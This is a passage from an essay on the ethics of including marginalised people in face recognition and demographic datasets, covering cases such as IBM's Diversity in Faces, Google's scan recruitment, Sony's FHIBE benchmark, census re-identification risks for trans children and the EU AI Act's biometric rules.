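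In a 2026 interview on PRINT Magazine's *Design Matters*, Buolamwini says that better datasets were never a complete answer because "accurate systems can be abused". She now asks what kind of technologies we want in society, much as Benjamin did in 2019. The main remaining difference is that Buolamwini's moratorium would end once Congress had adopted suitable rules, while Keyes thinks no rule could make gender recognition acceptable.

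### What happened when people were included

Five cases of inclusion illustrate what can go wrong, and only some of them involve the police.

In 2018, the Chinese face recognition company CloudWalk signed an agreement with Zimbabwe. Benjamin describes the exchange without naming the company. Zimbabwe would get technology for its police and other agencies, and the company would get millions of faces, which would help its software tell ethnic groups apart. Zimbabweans would have no rights over the data or the systems built with it. African faces are scarce in most collections, so adding these would greatly improve the dataset, but the people pictured would mainly get more surveillance. Benjamin describes only the plan, so the case doesn't show whether the software improved.

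IBM released Diversity in Faces in January 2019 to help developers build fairer software. It contained measurements of about a million faces in photographs from Flickr. IBM's paper also reported that people with darker skin made up between 5.4% and 35.6% of the faces in each of seven existing datasets, figures that Buolamwini reproduced in her testimony. She also criticised researchers who collect faces without consent, and cited an NBC News investigation of the practice that covered IBM's dataset. The photographers had published their pictures under licences that allowed reuse, but a photographer can't consent on behalf of the person in the picture. Illinois residents sued IBM under a state law that requires permission to collect measurements of people's faces.

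In 2019, Google's contractors sought out people with dark skin. Newspapers reported that they offered $5 gift cards for face scans, including to homeless people in Atlanta, to improve the feature that unlocks Google's phones. MediaJustice's *Google reportedly targeted people with dark skin to improve facial recognition* quotes the activist Malkia Cyril, who said that nobody should aim to make such an invasive system more accurate. This seems a weak objection to a feature that phone owners can leave switched off, and the way the contractors found people is a better reason to object.

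Researchers at the University of North Carolina Wilmington collected YouTube videos in which 38 trans people had recorded the effects of hormone therapy, to find out whether software could still recognise someone whose face had changed. Os Keyes and Jeanie Austin investigated the dataset in *Feeling Fixes* (2022), partly by requesting public records, and found that the researchers had kept the videos in an unprotected online folder. The people who made the videos meant to help other trans people, but the researchers used the recordings as test material for border security research.

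Better matching could still help some trans people. Buolamwini cites reports that Uber shut trans drivers out of their accounts when its face check failed. But Uber could also fix this without building a dataset of trans people's faces, by letting drivers update their photographs or prove their identity another way.

The US census covers nearly everyone, and Keyes argued in Scientific American that the Census Bureau must improve how it anonymises data to protect vulnerable groups. Keyes's work on this with the health researcher Abraham Flaxman concerned trans children. The census asks only whether each person is male or female, but it asks again every ten years. Suppose a block has one four-year-old of a particular race in 2010, listed as male, and one fourteen-year-old of the same race in 2020, listed as female. Someone who reconstructed both records from the published tables might conclude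 that the child is trans. The conclusion could be wrong, because another family may have moved in.

Keyes and Flaxman simulated whether someone could identify trans children by linking their records across censuses and looking for a change in recorded sex. They used simulated data for Texas, where the governor had ordered child abuse investigations into families who got medical treatment for trans children. The results suggested that linking the records could expose hundreds of children. The census has no category for trans people, so it can't show how they fare, but it could still help someone find them.

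### Four remedies

| Remedy | What it can repair | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Adding people | Low accuracy for a group that has a label | The purpose of the system |
| Adding categories | A group's absence from the results | Guessing from appearance, if nobody asks the person |
| Dropping the inference | Both wrong and missing labels | Face matching, and other companies' products |
| Refusing the system | Exposure to the system | The need for another way to do the job |

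The skin cancer programs are the best evidence for adding people, since balancing the training data did not close the gaps in face matching.

Sony's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which Alice Xiang and colleagues published in *Nature* in November 2025, is an attempt to add people properly. It has 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, who consented, received payment and can withdraw their images. They also reported their own pronouns and ancestry, so nobody had to guess these from their faces.

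Getting consent costs money and limits a dataset's size. FaceNet-style collections from the web contain millions of images, while FHIBE is too small to train a large model. It is meant for testing, and Sony restricts its use as training data. A group that made up 1% of FHIBE would have about 20 people, too few to estimate the group's error rate precisely.

The self-reported labels were still useful. Xiang's team found that some models were less accurate for people who use "she/her" pronouns and traced part of this to their more varied hairstyles, which resembles the earlier findings on hair and gender classification. They also found that a vision-language model sometimes gave stereotyped answers about people's jobs or supposed crimes, more often for some groups than others. Better test data can reveal such problems, but it can't stop a company from using a system for surveillance.

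Adding categories works when people can choose for themselves. Even then, Keyes points out in *Counting the Countless*, an analyst who lets people write in their gender will usually have to group the answers and decide, for example, whether "bigender" and "nonbinary" belong together. This loses information, but much less than a form with two options does. Keyes also worries that more options on official IDs mainly help people who can afford a new ID and don't mind the state's attention.

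The removal of gender identity questions from US federal surveys is a good argument for including people in data. Health agencies can't measure trans people's needs without asking who is trans, although the answers could help a hostile official find them. A survey can reduce this risk because it needs only a sample to estimate a rate, whereas the census has to record everyone.

Software that classifies photographs is a harder case, since a longer list of labels wouldn't tell it which one a person would choose.

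In February 2020, Google's image service stopped labelling people "man" or "woman" and began using "person". Google said that appearance alone can't reveal gender. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire its classifiers for gender, age, emotion, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup. In a statement quoted by the Algorithmic Justice League, Microsoft ruled out a "general-purpose system", but it kept some of these functions for an app that describes the world to blind people.

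Other companies still offered gender classification in 2025, including Amazon through Rekognition and Megvii through Face++. Amazon warns customers that the result reflects appearance, not gender identity, and advises against using it for decisions about people's rights or access to services. The warning is sensible, but it works only if customers read and follow it.

Dropping gender labels can also make bias harder to find. Hong and colleagues, for example, needed Rekognition's labels to discover that a filter removed a larger share of images of women than of men. FHIBE has better labels for such tests, but only for its own images.

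People can refuse a system alone or as a group. Airport travellers who refuse alone face an irritated officer and a queue behind them. Groups have had more success. According to Buolamwini, 134 tenants in Brooklyn filed a formal objection in 2019 to their landlord's plan for a face recognition entry system. More than 90% of the residents were people of colour, and the landlord had not asked the supplier how accurate the system was for different groups. The landlord dropped the plan later that year.

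Benjamin describes a 2015 law in Kuwait that required citizens, residents and visitors to give DNA samples and made refusal a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison or a $33,000 fine. The resulting genetic database would have been one of the most inclusive in the world, but critics feared that officials would use it to deny citizenship to the Bidoon, a stateless minority. A court struck the law down in 2017.

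A ban also means losing correct matches. British police complained about lost leads when they briefly raised their threshold for a match, and some of those leads could have solved serious crimes. Supporters of a ban therefore have to weigh this loss against the harm to people whom police wrongly or unfairly pursue. In *Fitting the description*, Damien Williams argues that researchers and policymakers should ask whether some systems ought to exist before asking how to improve them.

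### What European law allows

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that use biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. It doesn't ban gender classification, though campaigners had wanted both banned. HOLO's *Os Keyes in Support of Banning Algorithmic Detection of Gender* quotes Keyes saying that gender detection software makes gendered decisions "a lot more difficult to challenge".

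The Act treats software that sorts people by protected characteristics as high-risk, which probably includes most gender classifiers. Developers would have to check these classifiers for bias and document their data. These duties were to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest. The Act also requires organisations that use biometric categorisation to tell the people exposed to it, with exceptions for law enforcement.

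Several of the Act's rules affect whether developers can add missing people. It bans the indiscriminate collection of faces from the internet or CCTV for face recognition databases. But it lets developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as race, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Its ban on inferring race has an exception for labelling lawfully acquired datasets, so a developer can sort such a dataset by race to check its balance but can't sell software that sorts shoppers by race.

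### When inclusion helps

Three questions help separate the cases: whether the person wants the service, whether they can refuse it, and who suffers when it makes a mistake.

| System | Does the person want it? | Can they refuse? | Who bears the errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer diagnosis | Usually | Usually | The patient |
| Unlocking a phone by face | Yes, if they switch it on | Yes, with a passcode | The owner |
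| Uber's face check | They want the work, not the check | Not without losing work | The driver |
| Airport face scans | They want to fly | Officially yes, but often not easily | The traveller |
| Police gallery search | No | No | The person wrongly matched |
| Immigration agents' face scans | No | No | The person scanned |

For the first two systems, better data helps the people it includes, and they can leave if it doesn't. The answer is less clear for the Uber check. Drivers would benefit from fewer errors, but they would benefit as much from another way to prove their identity.

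The last row describes Mobile Fortify, a phone app that US immigration agents use to scan the faces of people they meet and search several government databases. Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026), in *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, report that agents used it in Minnesota in 2026, during a campaign that included an estimated 4,000 arrests, according to the city of Minneapolis. According to a government document that 404 Media obtained in 2025, people can't decline a scan. More accurate software would protect citizens who are now misidentified, but it would also help agents find the migrants they are looking for.

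Britain's plan to estimate asylum seekers' ages from their faces is harder to judge. In *EFF Joins 60+ Groups Urging the UK to Halt Face Estimation*, Collings (2026) reports that human rights groups have asked the government to stop it. Accuracy matters because an unaccompanied child whom the software takes for an adult could lose protections meant for children. But to improve the software, developers would need the faces and true ages of many asylum-seeking children. These children are in a poor position to refuse, and their ages are often uncertain, which is why officials wanted the software.

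The three questions are about the finished system, not how developers got the data. Google's phone feature passes all three, but its contractors still recruited homeless people for $5. The questions also treat a group as if its members agreed. A Black shopkeeper who has been robbed and a Black protester may want different things from police software, and including both in a dataset doesn't settle who should get their way.
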